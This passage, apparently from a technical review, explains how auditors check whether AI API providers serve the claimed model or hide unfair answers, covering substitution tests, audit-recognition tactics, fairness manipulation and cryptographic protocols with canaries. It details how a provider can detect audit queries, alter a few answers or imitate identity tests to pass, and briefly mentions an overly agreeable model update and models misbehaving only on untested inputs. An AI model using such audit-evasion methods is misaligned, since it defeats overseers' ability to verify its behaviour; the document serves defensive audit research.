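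Zhu and colleagues count the detection of a hidden system prompt as a success, because the prompts in their experiments disabled the model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues count it as a false accusation, because the weights are unchanged. Both positions are reasonable, since the two groups are testing different claims. A customer who wants the bare model can fairly object to any undisclosed prompt, but an auditor who finds that the answers differ should report only the difference, not accuse the provider of swapping the model.

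Even very simple questions don't avoid the problem. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* describes a test that asks a model five questions, 50 times each, and has it pick an answer from a list. The test distinguished 16 models well when they ran with the requested settings, and an audit cost less than five cents for each of the four models whose costs the study reports. But when a reseller served the right DeepSeek model with an added instruction, such as to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format, the model passed at most 1% of audits.

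### When the vendor has the only copy

The rank test and API-TAIL need the model's weights, because they use its probabilities to score each answer. They can't check closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 Astra, whose weights only the vendor and perhaps a few partners have. The model equality test and AgentProv need only samples of the model's output, so they can check a reseller against the vendor's API. Wang and colleagues used AgentProv to compare nine OpenAI models on OpenRouter with the same models on OpenAI's own API, and found no difference for any of them.

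Comparing a reseller's outputs with the vendor's requires the auditor to trust the vendor instead of the reseller. If OpenAI quietly replaced a model on its own API and OpenRouter passed requests along faithfully, their outputs would still match. And if OpenAI updated the model between the auditor's two sets of requests, an honest reseller could fail the test.

Checking the vendor against its own API would be circular, because a closed model's name refers to whatever the vendor currently serves under it. An open model's name refers to fixed, published weights, so anyone can check whether a service departs from them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days, but the model was called GPT-4o throughout. Neither version was a substitute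 for the "real" GPT-4o in the way that an 8-bit copy of Llama is a substitute for the full-precision model.

An auditor can still find out whether a closed model has changed. Gao and colleagues point out that the reference answers in their test can come from the same API at an earlier date. The auditor saves a large set of answers, sends the same prompts a month later and runs the test. A clear difference is good evidence that the service changed in between, if the test allows for routine variation. It doesn't show which version was better, or whether the cause was new weights, a system prompt or different hardware.

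Comparing an API's current answers with its earlier ones is most useful when the vendor has promised that the model will not change. Some vendors offer dated versions of a model so that developers get consistent behaviour. If a dated version's answers change substantially, the auditor has evidence that the vendor broke its promise, and doesn't need the weights to get it. An auditor can also compare answers from two accounts or regions at the same time to check whether customers who request the same model get the same service.

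Some vendors report changes to their own systems. OpenAI returns a field called system_fingerprint with its answers, which identifies the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these values for six model names over two months. None of the names, including dated versions, kept a stable enough configuration for an auditor to be sure of reaching the same system later. Many of the changes may have had little effect on the answers, since a configuration includes hardware and software as well as weights. An auditor also has to assume that the vendor reports the field truthfully, so an unchanged value wouldn't prove that the service was unchanged.

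Someone who tracks a model for a long time should compare each month's answers with the original ones. If they compare only with the previous month's, small changes could add up to a large one unnoticed. They should also use a stricter threshold for repeated tests, because twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false positive rate, would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years in which nothing changed.

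Tracking can't detect a substitution made before it began. If a vendor advertises one model and serves a cheaper one from the first day, the auditor's saved answers will come from the cheaper model, and every later comparison will pass.

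## Providers that substitute only some answers or recognise a test

A dishonest provider can send most requests to the claimed model and the rest to a cheaper one. It can also try to identify an auditor's requests and answer those with the claimed model. Either way, the auditor receives fewer substituted answers, and for most tests the work needed to detect them rises much faster than their number falls.

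### How mixing weakens a comparison

Let P be the claimed model's distribution of answers to a prompt, and Q the substitute's. If the substitute gives a share s of the answers, the auditor receives answers from the mixture

(1 − s)P + sQ.

The model equality test compares such answers by counting matching words. Let a be the average number of matches between two of the claimed model's answers, b the average between two of the substitute's, and c the average between one answer from each. If the substitute gives every answer, the MMD (strictly, the squared MMD) is a + b − 2c. In a mixture, two API answers both come from the claimed model with probability (1 − s)², both from the substitute with probability s², and one from each with probability 2s(1 − s). The MMD becomes

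a + [(1 − s)²a + 2s(1 − s)c + s²b] − 2[(1 − s)a + sc] = s²(a + b − 2c).

In the earlier example about the sea, the MMD was 1.625. If the substitute had given only 20% of the API's answers, the expected value would have been 0.065, and at 10% it would have been 0.016.

When two distributions are almost identical, the chance variation in the MMD is roughly inversely proportional to the number of answers. The auditor therefore needs about 1/s² times as many answers to get an equally clear result, or 25 times as many when 20% of answers are substituted and 100 times as many when 10% are. The rank test follows the same rule, because mixing multiplies the ranks' deviation from an even spread by s.

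Now suppose that a single substituted answer would be enough to prove substitution, as it might if every answer came with a reliable record of the model that wrote it. The chance that n random queries include at least one substituted answer is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so the number of queries needed grows roughly as 1/s. The table compares this number with the number needed for the coin question from the first section, to which the claimed model answers "heads" half the time and the substitute 80% of the time. Both columns give the number of answers needed for 95% power, and the coin test has a false positive rate of at most about 5%.

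| Share of answers from the substitute | Coin question | One substituted answer is proof |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 | 1 |
| 20% | about 750 | 14 |
| 10% | about 3,000 | 29 |
| 1% | about 300,000 | 299 |

Output tests normally can't prove anything from one answer, because the claimed model might have written the same words. The right-hand column shows roughly how well any test could do. If none of the auditor's queries reaches the substitute, the answers are the same as an honest provider's. A test's power therefore can't exceed its false positive rate plus the chance that at least one query reaches the substitute. With ten queries at s = 10%, that chance is 65%, so a test with a 5% false positive rate can't have more than 70% power.

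### Averages and odd answers

Cai and colleagues measured how well the model equality test detects a provider that substitutes only some answers. They asked two Llama models with 70 billion weights to continue 25 Wikipedia passages, and replaced some of the answers with ones from 8-bit copies of the models. When the copies supplied 20% of the answers, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false positive rate. With smaller models, the power was below 20% even when the copy gave every answer.

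*API-TAIL* did much better at a lower share of substituted answers. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it had at least 69% power in 13 of 16 trials, each pairing a substitute model with a way of sending requests. The median power was 99%.

One reason for the gap is the choice of substitute. An 8-bit copy gives nearly the same answers as the original, so the signal is weak even when every answer comes from the copy. When 20% do, only a twenty-fifth of that signal is left. Mei and colleagues substituted different models, such as an older release, a smaller relative or another company's model. Many quantized copies pass their test, so it doesn't solve the problem that made the model equality test fail in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

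The other reason is that one test averages over all the answers, which dilutes the substitute's answers among the honest ones, whereas *API-TAIL* counts individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give. At 10% substitution, 200 requests produce about 20 substituted answers. If half of them are unlikely enough to count, the auditor finds about ten, above the test's threshold of between five and eight.

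Mei and colleagues also tried their recalibrated version of the model equality test with ten answers per prompt, as in the test's original design. It had no power against either of two substitutes, even at 25% substitution.

The square rule still partly applies to counting odd answers, because honest providers also produce a few. When the substituted share is large, the substitute's odd answers easily outnumber these. In *API-TAIL*'s results, going from 25% to 10% substitution takes about three times as many requests for the same power, while the square rule predicts six. But going from 10% to 5% takes about four times as many, as the rule predicts. With one substitute, for example, 100 requests gave 53% power at 10% substitution, and 400 requests gave 57% at 5%.

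More requests also don't help if the substitute's answers aren't unusual. When the developer's own platform served the previous release of the claimed Qwen model and the answers were long, the test had at most 7% power, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

Tests based on chosen questions also have trouble detecting a provider that substitutes only a small share of its answers. Fang and colleagues replayed their factual questions with some of the answers taken from another model. For four substitutes of the same class as the claimed model, the test reached 95% power once the substitute gave 34% to 75% of the answers, depending on the substitute. Asking the questions twice lowered this range to 22% to 55%. For four cheaper substitutes, asking twice gave the same power at shares of 15% to 34%.

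*What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of resellers, found an equally wide range of detection rates in its simulations. Its test flagged every mixture in which Claude Haiku or a GLM model supplied a quarter of the answers. When a model called Luna substituted for Claude Opus, the test flagged 54.2% of mixtures in which Luna supplied a quarter of the answers and 99.5% of those in which it supplied half. An auditor who reports that a test "detects 25% substitution" should therefore also name the substitute.

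A customer seeking a refund would also want to know how many answers were affected. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes a method that estimates a lower bound on the share of answers that were substituted. When the right model ran at a slightly different temperature, the estimate was 4% and the method flagged 8% of audits. When a different model answered, the estimate was 53% and the method flagged 78% of audits. Distinguishing these cases is useful because a small change to every answer can produce the same average as a large change to a few.

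All these calculations treat s as a constant, but Zhu and colleagues allow it to depend on the prompt and on the customer's earlier prompts. A provider might use the substitute for 5% of maths questions and 60% of small talk, and an auditor who sent only maths questions would estimate s at 5%. An adversarial provider would want s to be lowest on the auditor's questions.

### When the provider recognises the auditor

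Suppose the provider recognises a fraction r of the audit queries and answers them with the claimed model. It treats the remaining queries like ordinary traffic. The share of substituted answers that reaches the auditor is then

s(1 − r).

If s = 10% and r = 90%, ordinary customers get the substitute for one answer in ten, but the auditor gets it for only one in a hundred. The 1% row of the table above therefore applies to the auditor, instead of the 10% row. With the coin question, the auditor needs about 300,000 answers instead of 3,000. Even with a test in which one substituted answer is proof, the auditor needs 299 queries instead of 29.

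At r = 1 the auditor receives only genuine answers. These have the same distribution as an honest provider's answers, so a test with a 5% false positive rate flags the dishonest provider 5% of the time, as often as an honest one. Collecting more answers or using a better statistic wouldn't change this.

Checking log probabilities as well as text doesn't catch a provider that uses the genuine model to answer the queries it recognises as tests. Cai and colleagues call this tactic benchmark evasion, and point out that the provider can also return the genuine model's log probabilities for those queries.

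Recognition doesn't have to be precise, because a provider that mistakes an ordinary query for a test only loses the money it would have saved on that answer. If its software were as accurate as what Hoque and colleagues built to recognise known image tests, a provider could use the substitute for 95% of ordinary customers' queries and at most 4% of the auditor's.

Many official audits start with r close to 1 because regulators typically declare their audits or make them easy to detect (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*). The next section explains the cryptographic method they propose for hiding which of a large set of answers the regulator will use.

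### Volkswagen and Meta

Volkswagen is the best-known example of a company whose product recognised a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that software in the company's diesel cars turned the emissions controls fully on only during official laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

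The laboratory test followed a fixed, published routine with the car on rollers, so the software could recognise it from signs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position. Taking more exhaust samples in the laboratory wouldn't have exposed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust while driving on ordinary roads. In the notation above, r was close to 1 in the laboratory and close to 0 on the road.

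The case shows that a large company built test recognition into a product that passed official tests for years. It also suggests that an auditor who suspects a provider of recognising test queries should look for a different kind of query before collecting more of the same. It isn't evidence that any AI provider does this.

An AI provider would have some advantages that Volkswagen lacked. Volkswagen's software was in cars that other people owned, so investigators could eventually examine it. An API provider keeps its software on its own machines and can change it at any time. It also receives an account name and payment details with the queries, whereas Volkswagen's software could not identify the driver. But many of an API's customers could become auditors, and sending a query costs less than fitting measuring equipment to a car.

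A more recent case involves Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. According to internal documents that Reuters (2025) reviewed, Meta learned that Japanese regulators were searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms, as a "simple test" of how well it dealt with scams. Staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most to find scam ads, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. According to one memo, the searches had turned up fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none in the last four days.

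Meta then added the tactic to what the documents call a "general global playbook" for other countries. It also made its systems recheck every ad that appeared in a new Ad Library search, so a regulator's search could trigger a clean-up of the results.

Meta told Reuters that there was nothing misleading about this. It said it had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library, so fewer scam ads in the library meant fewer on the platforms. It also said that user reports of scams had halved over the past year. This is a reasonable defence of the deletions, which did protect people from those ads. But it doesn't make the cleaned searches a fair sample of the ads that other keywords would have found.

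Godinot and colleagues present the case as a warning about audits whose queries the audited company can observe. They write that Meta avoided a regulatory crackdown this way, but Reuters' evidence is weaker than that claim. Japan didn't impose the advertiser checks Meta had feared, and a prominent legislator said fraudulent ads were decreasing, but the ministry declined to comment on its reasons.

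Volkswagen's cars behaved differently during the test, so the same-service assumption failed. That assumption held for Meta, which showed regulators and the public the same library, but the coverage assumption failed because the regulators' usual keywords no longer represented the rest of the ads. An AI provider could do something similar to Meta by improving its answers to well-known test questions without fixing the model's other faults. An auditor who compared two accounts would find no difference, since both would get the improved answers.

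### Would passing every test mean running the model?

An auditor who can't rely on fixed questions might ask unpredictable ones instead. Bruckner thinks this would leave a dishonest provider with little to gain. He argues that his one-word questions don't depend on exact wording, so an auditor can rephrase or translate them for each audit and scatter them among ordinary requests. A provider that tried to filter them out would have to treat many harmless everyday questions as suspect and pay for the genuine model to answer them.

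The provider could instead make the substitute imitate the claimed model. Bruckner considers this self-defeating because matching the claimed model on arbitrary prompts is "tantamount to running" it. If a cheaper system could match every answer, customers would have little reason to complain about quality.

The usual reply is that this conclusion is correct, but auditors don't send arbitrary prompts. Bruckner's published test has only ten kinds of question, and LLMmap, the identification tool used in the audit of unofficial resellers, has eight. A substitute could learn to name the claimed model's favourite colours and cities without learning to write software as well as that model does. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, report that a weaker model can pass several published identity tests while doing ordinary tasks about as well as before.

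That result is strong evidence that passing a published test doesn't prove a model's identity. It doesn't refute the argument about arbitrary prompts, since the tests used known methods and limited sets of prompts. The dispute is therefore mostly about how close a real audit can come to the ideal. Bruckner claims only that his test raises the cost of cheating, and he left to future work an experiment on whether rewording the prompts changes the answers. If it does, the auditor will need new reference answers for every new wording.

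The imitation argument also doesn't apply to a provider that recognises tests, because it can answer the auditor with the genuine model and doesn't need a good imitation. Unpredictable questions help against such a provider only if they also look like ordinary traffic. The rank test comes closest to this, but Zhu and colleagues took their prompts from a public collection that a provider can also download.

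### Secret, scattered and donated queries

Keeping the questions secret stops a provider from preparing for them, but only for one audit, because the provider receives every question and can store it. An auditor should therefore write new questions each time, preferably in the style of real customers' requests. This is fairly easy for an open model, since the auditor can generate new reference answers on their own copy. New questions don't hide who is asking, however, so a regulator who sends them from an account in its own name may still face r = 1.

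Spreading queries over many accounts deals with that problem. Suppose the provider has a 90% chance of recognising each of an auditor's accounts, independently of the others. An auditor with one account then has a 90% chance of receiving only genuine answers. With 20 accounts, the chance that the provider recognises them all falls to 12%.

On average, only two of the 20 accounts will go unrecognised, so the overall share of substituted answers the auditor receives is still s(1 − r), but those answers are concentrated in a few accounts. If the provider gives every unrecognised customer the substitute, two accounts will consistently receive different answers from the other 18. The auditor can detect this without a copy of the model by comparing the accounts with one another. Using separate accounts helps less if they share a payment card or ask noticeably similar questions, because the provider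 could then recognise them as a group.

Using several accounts also makes it easier to find accidental faults. The routing bug that Anthropic reported tended to affect the same customers repeatedly. With a bug like that, three hundred queries from one account might reveal little more than one, since most would go to the same server. Three hundred queries from separate accounts would be much closer to the independent draws assumed in the table.

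The most promising option may be to audit answers that customers have already received. If customers donate their old prompts and answers, the provider can't go back and replace those answers with ones from a better model. Even if it knows about the donation scheme, any answer it sends could be audited unless it can predict who will donate. To avoid being caught, it would have to guess which customers to treat honestly, and each extra customer it included would reduce its savings.

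The rank test and *API-TAIL* could use donated answers from ordinary conversations, but the model equality test needs repeated answers to the same prompt. The auditor also needs the rest of each conversation, including any system prompt that the customer's software added, to reproduce the model's full input.

Customers may not want to share private conversations, and those who do may ask different questions from other customers. A sample mostly from programmers wouldn't reveal a substitute that answered only medical questions. The auditor also has to trust the donors, because plain text doesn't prove where it came from. A competitor could submit answers from a cheap model and blame the provider, and a guilty provider could claim this had happened.

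## Fairness audits and the number of answers a provider must alter

A provider can hide unfair treatment by running its usual model, with no substitute, and changing a few of the answers it sends to the auditor. This is easiest when the answers are simple decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or remove a post, because a fairness audit often reduces hundreds of decisions to one number.

### Two answers out of 400

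Demographic parity requires a model to give favourable answers to two groups of people at the same rate. An auditor measures the gap d between the two rates and passes the provider if d is no larger than a tolerance e.

Suppose a regulator sends a bank's loan model 400 applications, 200 from men and 200 from women, and tolerates a gap in approval rates of up to 0.10. The model approves 122 men (61%) and 100 women (50%). The gap is 0.11, so the bank should fail. If the bank reports two of the rejected women as approved, the women's rate rises to 51% and the bank passes.

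Godinot and colleagues prove that no provider can do it with fewer. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1 divided by the size of that group, so the provider needs at least

(d − e) × (size of the smaller group)

alterations, rounded up. An unbalanced audit is even easier to fool. If only 40 of the 400 applicants were women, one extra approval would shrink the gap by 0.025, and the bank could hide an excess of 0.01 by changing a single answer.

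Demographic parity ignores whether the decisions are correct, so the bank can change its answer for any rejected woman. Another common measure, equal opportunity, compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval, such as applicants who would repay the loan. This limits which answers the bank can usefully change, but it also makes the groups smaller, so the bank may need to alter even fewer answers.

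### Certifying the interface

Regulators often query a platform through an interface that the platform sets up for audits. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that if this interface is the auditor's only source of information, no test can detect manipulation that satisfies the fairness threshold.

The proof has two cases. If no possible set of answers to the auditor's questions would pass, every provider fails, honest or not, and the audit is useless. If some set of answers would pass, a dishonest provider can return that set. An honest provider with a fair model could have given the same answers, so the auditor cannot tell the two apart. Passing the audit therefore certifies only the answers the auditor received, and customers may get different ones.

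Much depends on the auditor having no other information. An auditor who knows how lenders normally behave might well be suspicious if the bank approved an applicant with no income and a history of unpaid debts, but that knowledge comes from outside the audit. Without such knowledge, sending more questions through the same interface only gives a more precise estimate of how fair that interface's answers are.

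Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found a similar pattern when they trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied each one's data, computing capacity and access to the tested model. Data and computing capacity mattered more for estimating a fairness gap, while access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting that a provider had reported the model's answer to a different input. Their classifiers were small and simulated, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for commercial systems.

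### A second source of answers

An auditor without access to the model's internals can compare the answers from the audit interface with those ordinary users see. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point to the 2024 European elections, when researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official API and its public site. If the two sources describe every case identically and an honest provider would always give the same answer, a single mismatch exposes manipulation.

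The records rarely match exactly. For example, an audit interface for a recruitment tool might have a field for gender, while the public site accepts only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from first names. A simple rule based on the last letter was right for 94.2% of the French names in Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' tests. In 127 cross-checks, wrong guesses alone would produce about seven mismatches, so the auditor should accuse the provider only if there are more than 12.

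In a test of this method, a simulated income classifier gave women a favourable answer only 0.24 times as often as men. Fairness was measured by this ratio, rather than by the difference between the two rates, because US employment guidelines set a threshold ratio of 0.8. To reach 0.8 on the audit interface, the provider had to reverse 32% of the women's unfavourable answers. Using 127 of its 750 queries as cross-checks, the auditor detected this 70% of the time. Detection fell to 37% when the provider reversed only the answers of the women who had come closest to a favourable answer.

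About 340 cross-checks raised detection of the simpler manipulation to 100%, but left fewer queries for measuring the ratio. The paper gives a formula for the smallest share of altered answers that could fool a single-source audit, and uses it to recommend a number of cross-checks. As printed, the formula always gives a negative share at the 0.8 threshold, so regulators should rely on the simulations instead.

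The provider must not influence the auditor's estimate of how accurate the guesses are. If it persuaded the auditor that names correctly predict gender only 66% of the time, the auditor would expect about 43 mismatches in 127 checks and could overlook the altered answers. The provider must also be unable to recognise the auditor on the public site, or the auditor will see two manipulated sources that agree.

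Spreading the questions among many organisations makes it harder for a provider to recognise them as an audit. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) propose that hospitals, employers and charities each query a language model with their own private cases and share only the totals for each group. Together they can cover far more of the population than one auditor could. In one of their tests, a language model flagged comments about Christians as toxic 23 percentage points less often than comments about Muslims.

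Pooling creates a new weakness, because an auditor who secretly works for the provider can invent totals. In a simple version of the scheme, two such auditors among 20 honest ones could make the language model appear fair. Biswas and colleagues reduce this risk by collecting the totals in many small rounds and giving less weight to auditors whose reports are inconsistent with their earlier ones. This reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78% on average. Their method still assumes the provider treats audit queries like any others.

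### Answers the auditor expects

An auditor who can't observe the public service may still know roughly what a good model would answer. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has cases with known correct answers, such as past loans that customers did or didn't repay. The auditor checks whether the provider's answers are fair and whether they match the known answers about as often as a competent model's would.

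The cases must be private, because a provider that knows what the auditor expects can look for a set of answers that is both fair and close enough to those expectations. Such a set must exist, or the auditor could have concluded that the provider was unfair without asking it anything. A public dataset therefore gives no protection against a provider that knows the auditor is using it.

A private dataset helps only to a limited extent. In the experiments, the provider had to guess the auditor's expectations, so it changed as few of its model's answers as it could. It used standard methods for making models fairer, but applied them only to the answers it gave the auditor. On tasks such as predicting whether people in Minnesota had a job, it could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points.

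Ordinary errors hide the manipulation, because even honest models in these experiments disagreed with the known answers on roughly 10% to 20% of cases. Hiding a gap of 10 percentage points in a balanced audit of 400 answers takes only 20 alterations, or 5% of the answers, and some of those may correct the model's mistakes. A strict auditor would accuse honest providers whose models were slightly worse than average, while a lenient one would leave room for cheating.

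Raising the number of queries to 5,000 eliminated the hidden gap on only one task, recognising whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling. This task was easier than the others, so competent models had similar error rates and the auditor could set a tight limit. Lending and hiring are more like the harder tasks, because nobody can predict perfectly who will repay a loan or do a job well.

### Models with limited room to change

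A provider might also pass an audit with a fair model and then switch to another. The auditor can limit this by requiring the provider to keep giving the same answers to the audited cases. The amount of protection depends on the kind of model the provider uses.

Suppose an auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above a certain income and rejects everyone else. If 1,000 applicants are sorted by income, the auditor can find the cutoff with about ten questions by repeatedly halving the range it could be in. Those answers determine all the others, so the lender can't later move the cutoff past any applicant without contradicting an answer it already gave.

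Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, call an audit manipulation-proof if all the models that the provider could be using and that fit the audited answers have almost the same demographic parity gap. The auditor needs to know the class of model, such as linear models or decision trees, but not the particular model.

Flexible models make this much harder. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a class of models that can produce any pattern of answers. One answer from such a model reveals nothing about the next. They prove that the gaps of two models that agree on all the audited cases can differ by as much as

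2 − (audited share of one group + audited share of the other).

The gap can range from −1 to 1, depending on which group the model favours, so two values of the gap can differ by at most 2. Auditing 10% of each group lowers this maximum only to 1.8. The maximum is the same whichever people the auditor chooses within each group, so no strategy can beat random sampling.

The same study tested linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of decision tree model, with audits that covered 10% of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, a provider using a linear model had little room for manipulation. With the most flexible models, a provider could shift the gap by almost the theoretical maximum on two of the three datasets. Large modern models are flexible enough to fit almost any pattern, so an auditor learns very little from knowing their type.

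Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a provider with unlimited flexibility can still change the gap in approval rates between two groups, even when the auditor makes the best choice of people to audit. Suppose a company approves 300 of 500 people in one group and 200 of 500 in another. It can widen the gap by approving the 200 it rejected in the first group and rejecting the 200 it approved in the second. If the auditor fixes the answers for 100 of these 400 people, the company can still change the other 300. Each change adds 1/500, so the gap can grow from 0.20 to 0.80.

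This calculation is for the worst case. When Verma and colleagues tested it on real classifiers, the gap grew less than the formula's maximum. A model with a gap of 0.80 would also probably make poor business decisions. The auditor still needs a way to enforce consistency. Asking the same questions again after the audit doesn't work if the provider has saved them and returns the old answers.

### Hiding the auditor's choice

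R²esPIR, a protocol that Godinot and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses cryptography to hide from a provider which of its answers the auditor will read. The provider and the auditor first agree on a large set of candidates, say 2,000 loan applications. The provider labels every one and sends a commitment that prevents it from changing the labels later. The auditor then picks 400 candidates at random and retrieves their labels without revealing which ones it picked.

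The retrieval relies on encryption that lets the provider calculate with numbers it can't read. In simplified form, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the position of the label it wants and a 0 everywhere else. The provider multiplies each label by the matching number and adds up the results. The zeros cancel all the other labels, so the total is an encrypted copy of the label the auditor wanted, which only the auditor can decrypt.

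Each lookup takes about a millisecond in a database large enough for a million yes-or-no labels. The auditor learns only the labels it retrieves, so the provider reveals no more about its model than in an ordinary audit. The provider doesn't have to change its model, but it must run the model on every candidate.

To catch false labels, the auditor includes some canaries, which are questions whose true answers it already knows from another source. Let m be the number of altered labels out of n, k the number of canaries, and q the probability that the provider fails to recognise a canary. The chance that at least one canary exposes the provider is

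1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

In an ordinary audit of 400 applications, the provider can hide an excess gap of 0.01 by altering two answers. Five canaries, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognised, would expose the provider 2% of the time. Godinot and colleagues calculate that with R²esPIR, the provider alters 220 of the 2,000 labels to get a 95% chance of passing. The same five canaries would then expose the provider 37% of the time.

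### Are 220 alterations necessary?

Godinot and colleagues conclude that their protocol forces a dishonest provider to falsify many more answers. The 220 comes from their Theorem 1, which gives the number of alterations as

(d − e + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min.

Here n_min is the size of the smaller group among the 400 retrieved labels, N_min is its size among the 2,000 candidates, and δ is the chance of failing that the provider accepts. With equal groups and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.209. Only 10 of the 220 alterations remove the excess gap of 0.01. The other 210 are a safety margin in case the auditor draws a sample with an unusually large gap.

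The theorem states that this many alterations "suffices" for the provider to pass, but it doesn't prove that a provider needs so many. The square root is a cautious upper limit on sampling error, and a more precise version in the paper's appendix reduces the 220 to 198. Because the figure changes with the limit used, it can't be taken as the true minimum.

A standard normal approximation is more realistic. The table applies it to the bank from the earlier example, which approves 61% of men and 50% of women, with a tolerance of 0.10 and 1,000 candidates of each sex. The chance of passing is for the fairness test alone, without the canaries.

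| What the provider does | Altered labels out of 2,000 | Chance of passing | Chance that a canary exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters nothing | 0 | 41% | 0% |
| Removes only the excess gap | 10 | 50% | 2% |
| Aims for a 95% chance of passing | about 84 | 95% | 16% |
| Removes the whole gap | 110 | 98% | 20% |

R²esPIR makes reliable cheating harder. A provider that wants to be 95% sure of passing has to alter about 4% of the labels, compared with 0.5% in an ordinary audit, and its risk of exposure rises from 2% to 16%. But 16% is less than half the 37% that the theorem's figure implies. A provider that accepts a 50% chance of passing faces no more risk from the canaries than in an ordinary audit. This might still be a poor strategy if audits are frequent, since the provider would pass five in a row only about 3% of the time.

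Adding candidates doesn't help by itself, because the chance of exposure depends on the share of labels altered, not the number. Ten alterations in 2,000 labels are no easier to find than two in 400. The protocol's advantage comes from the provider's uncertainty about the sample, which shrinks as the audit becomes more precise. If the auditor retrieved 4,000 labels from 20,000 candidates, the theorem's formula would give a 14% chance of exposure instead of 37%.

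The same uncertainty means that an honest provider whose gap is exactly at the tolerance would fail about half the time. An audit of 400 people is also too small to measure an excess of 0.01 reliably, so the bank in the table has a 41% chance of passing without altering any answers.

### Small tolerances and small groups

The theorem's recipe requires the provider to reduce the gap among all the candidates to e, the regulator's tolerance, minus the safety margin. The provider can't do this if the tolerance is smaller than the margin, because the gap can't be less than zero. The margin here is 0.209, so the figure of 220 alterations applies only if the regulator tolerates a gap of at least 21 percentage points, far more than the 10 in the bank example.

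Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that this happens in some of their experiments on real data, but by their published figures it happens in all seven. In these cases they assume that the provider removes the whole gap, and they calculate the risk of exposure from that assumption.

R²esPIR roughly doubles the detection rate in the paper's results because the provider is assumed to alter twice the share of labels. The paper sets each tolerance at half of the model's true gap. In an ordinary audit, the provider removes half the gap to reach the tolerance, while under R²esPIR the paper assumes that it removes all of it. If the provider removed only the excess under R²esPIR too, its risk of exposure would be about the same as in an ordinary audit.

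With those assumptions, the protocol performs best on COMPAS, a dataset about US criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute. Fifty canaries would expose the provider 90% of the time, compared with 68% in an ordinary audit. This dataset had the largest gap, 0.164.

The weakest result is on HateDay, a dataset of social media posts, where the audit compares posts in different languages. The smaller group makes up 8% of the 36,450 candidates, and the true gap is 0.008. The provider can remove the gap by altering 26 answers. Fifty canaries would expose this only 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% in an ordinary audit. The auditor would need about 4,000 canaries for a 90% chance of detection.

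Missing this manipulation may not matter much, since the provider would be hiding less than half a percentage point of excess unfairness. But the same arithmetic applies to larger gaps that affect small minorities. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling equal numbers from each group where possible. They also suggest making the provider label the smallest group first, so that it must make any later alterations in a larger group, where each has less effect.

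### Where the canaries come from

The canaries are the only part of R²esPIR that connects the provider's labels to the answers customers receive. The commitment stops the provider from changing its labels during the audit, but the provider can write false labels before committing. It could even label all 2,000 candidates with a fair model that it never uses for customers, and hiding the auditor's choice wouldn't reveal this.

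Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the true answers from crowdsourcing or the provider's public API. Crowdsourced answers can differ from the model's actual outputs because the model makes mistakes. On the credit card dataset in their experiments, the unaltered model was right about 82% of the time. If each canary had the same chance of an error, an honest provider would get at least one of five wrong in 63% of audits, so an auditor who treated every wrong answer as manipulation would accuse most honest providers.

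Answers from the public API avoid this problem, but the provider can record every question it has answered, compare that record with the candidate set, and give truthful labels for any application it has seen before. This could lower q from 80% to nearly zero, and more canaries wouldn't help. The auditor could make matches less informative by choosing mostly past customers as candidates, because the provider would then have a record of nearly all of them. But the auditor would also need the customers' own copies of their decisions to use as canaries.

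Even if the labels are true, they describe only the candidates. A provider that knows the candidate set could correct its decisions about those people and leave everyone else's unchanged, much as Meta cleaned up the results of regulators' ad searches. Godinot and colleagues say a stronger protocol would run the provider's model on encrypted applications, so that the provider never saw a list of candidates. They consider this too slow and restrictive for now.

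*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes an audit protocol that uses cryptographic proofs to bound a model's true fairness gap, even if the provider misbehaves during the audit. To protect customers, the auditor would also need evidence that the model in the proof is the one making decisions about them.

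## Behaviour that appears only on inputs the tester does not know

A provider can give auditors and customers the same model and still hide misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves only on certain inputs and no auditor sends any of them, every answer in the audit will be genuine and the model will pass. The same-service assumption holds here, but the coverage assumption fails.

### What clean tests rule out

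Suppose an auditor sends n random inputs and sees no bad behaviour. If the model misbehaves on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any p that would make the result less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains possible is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

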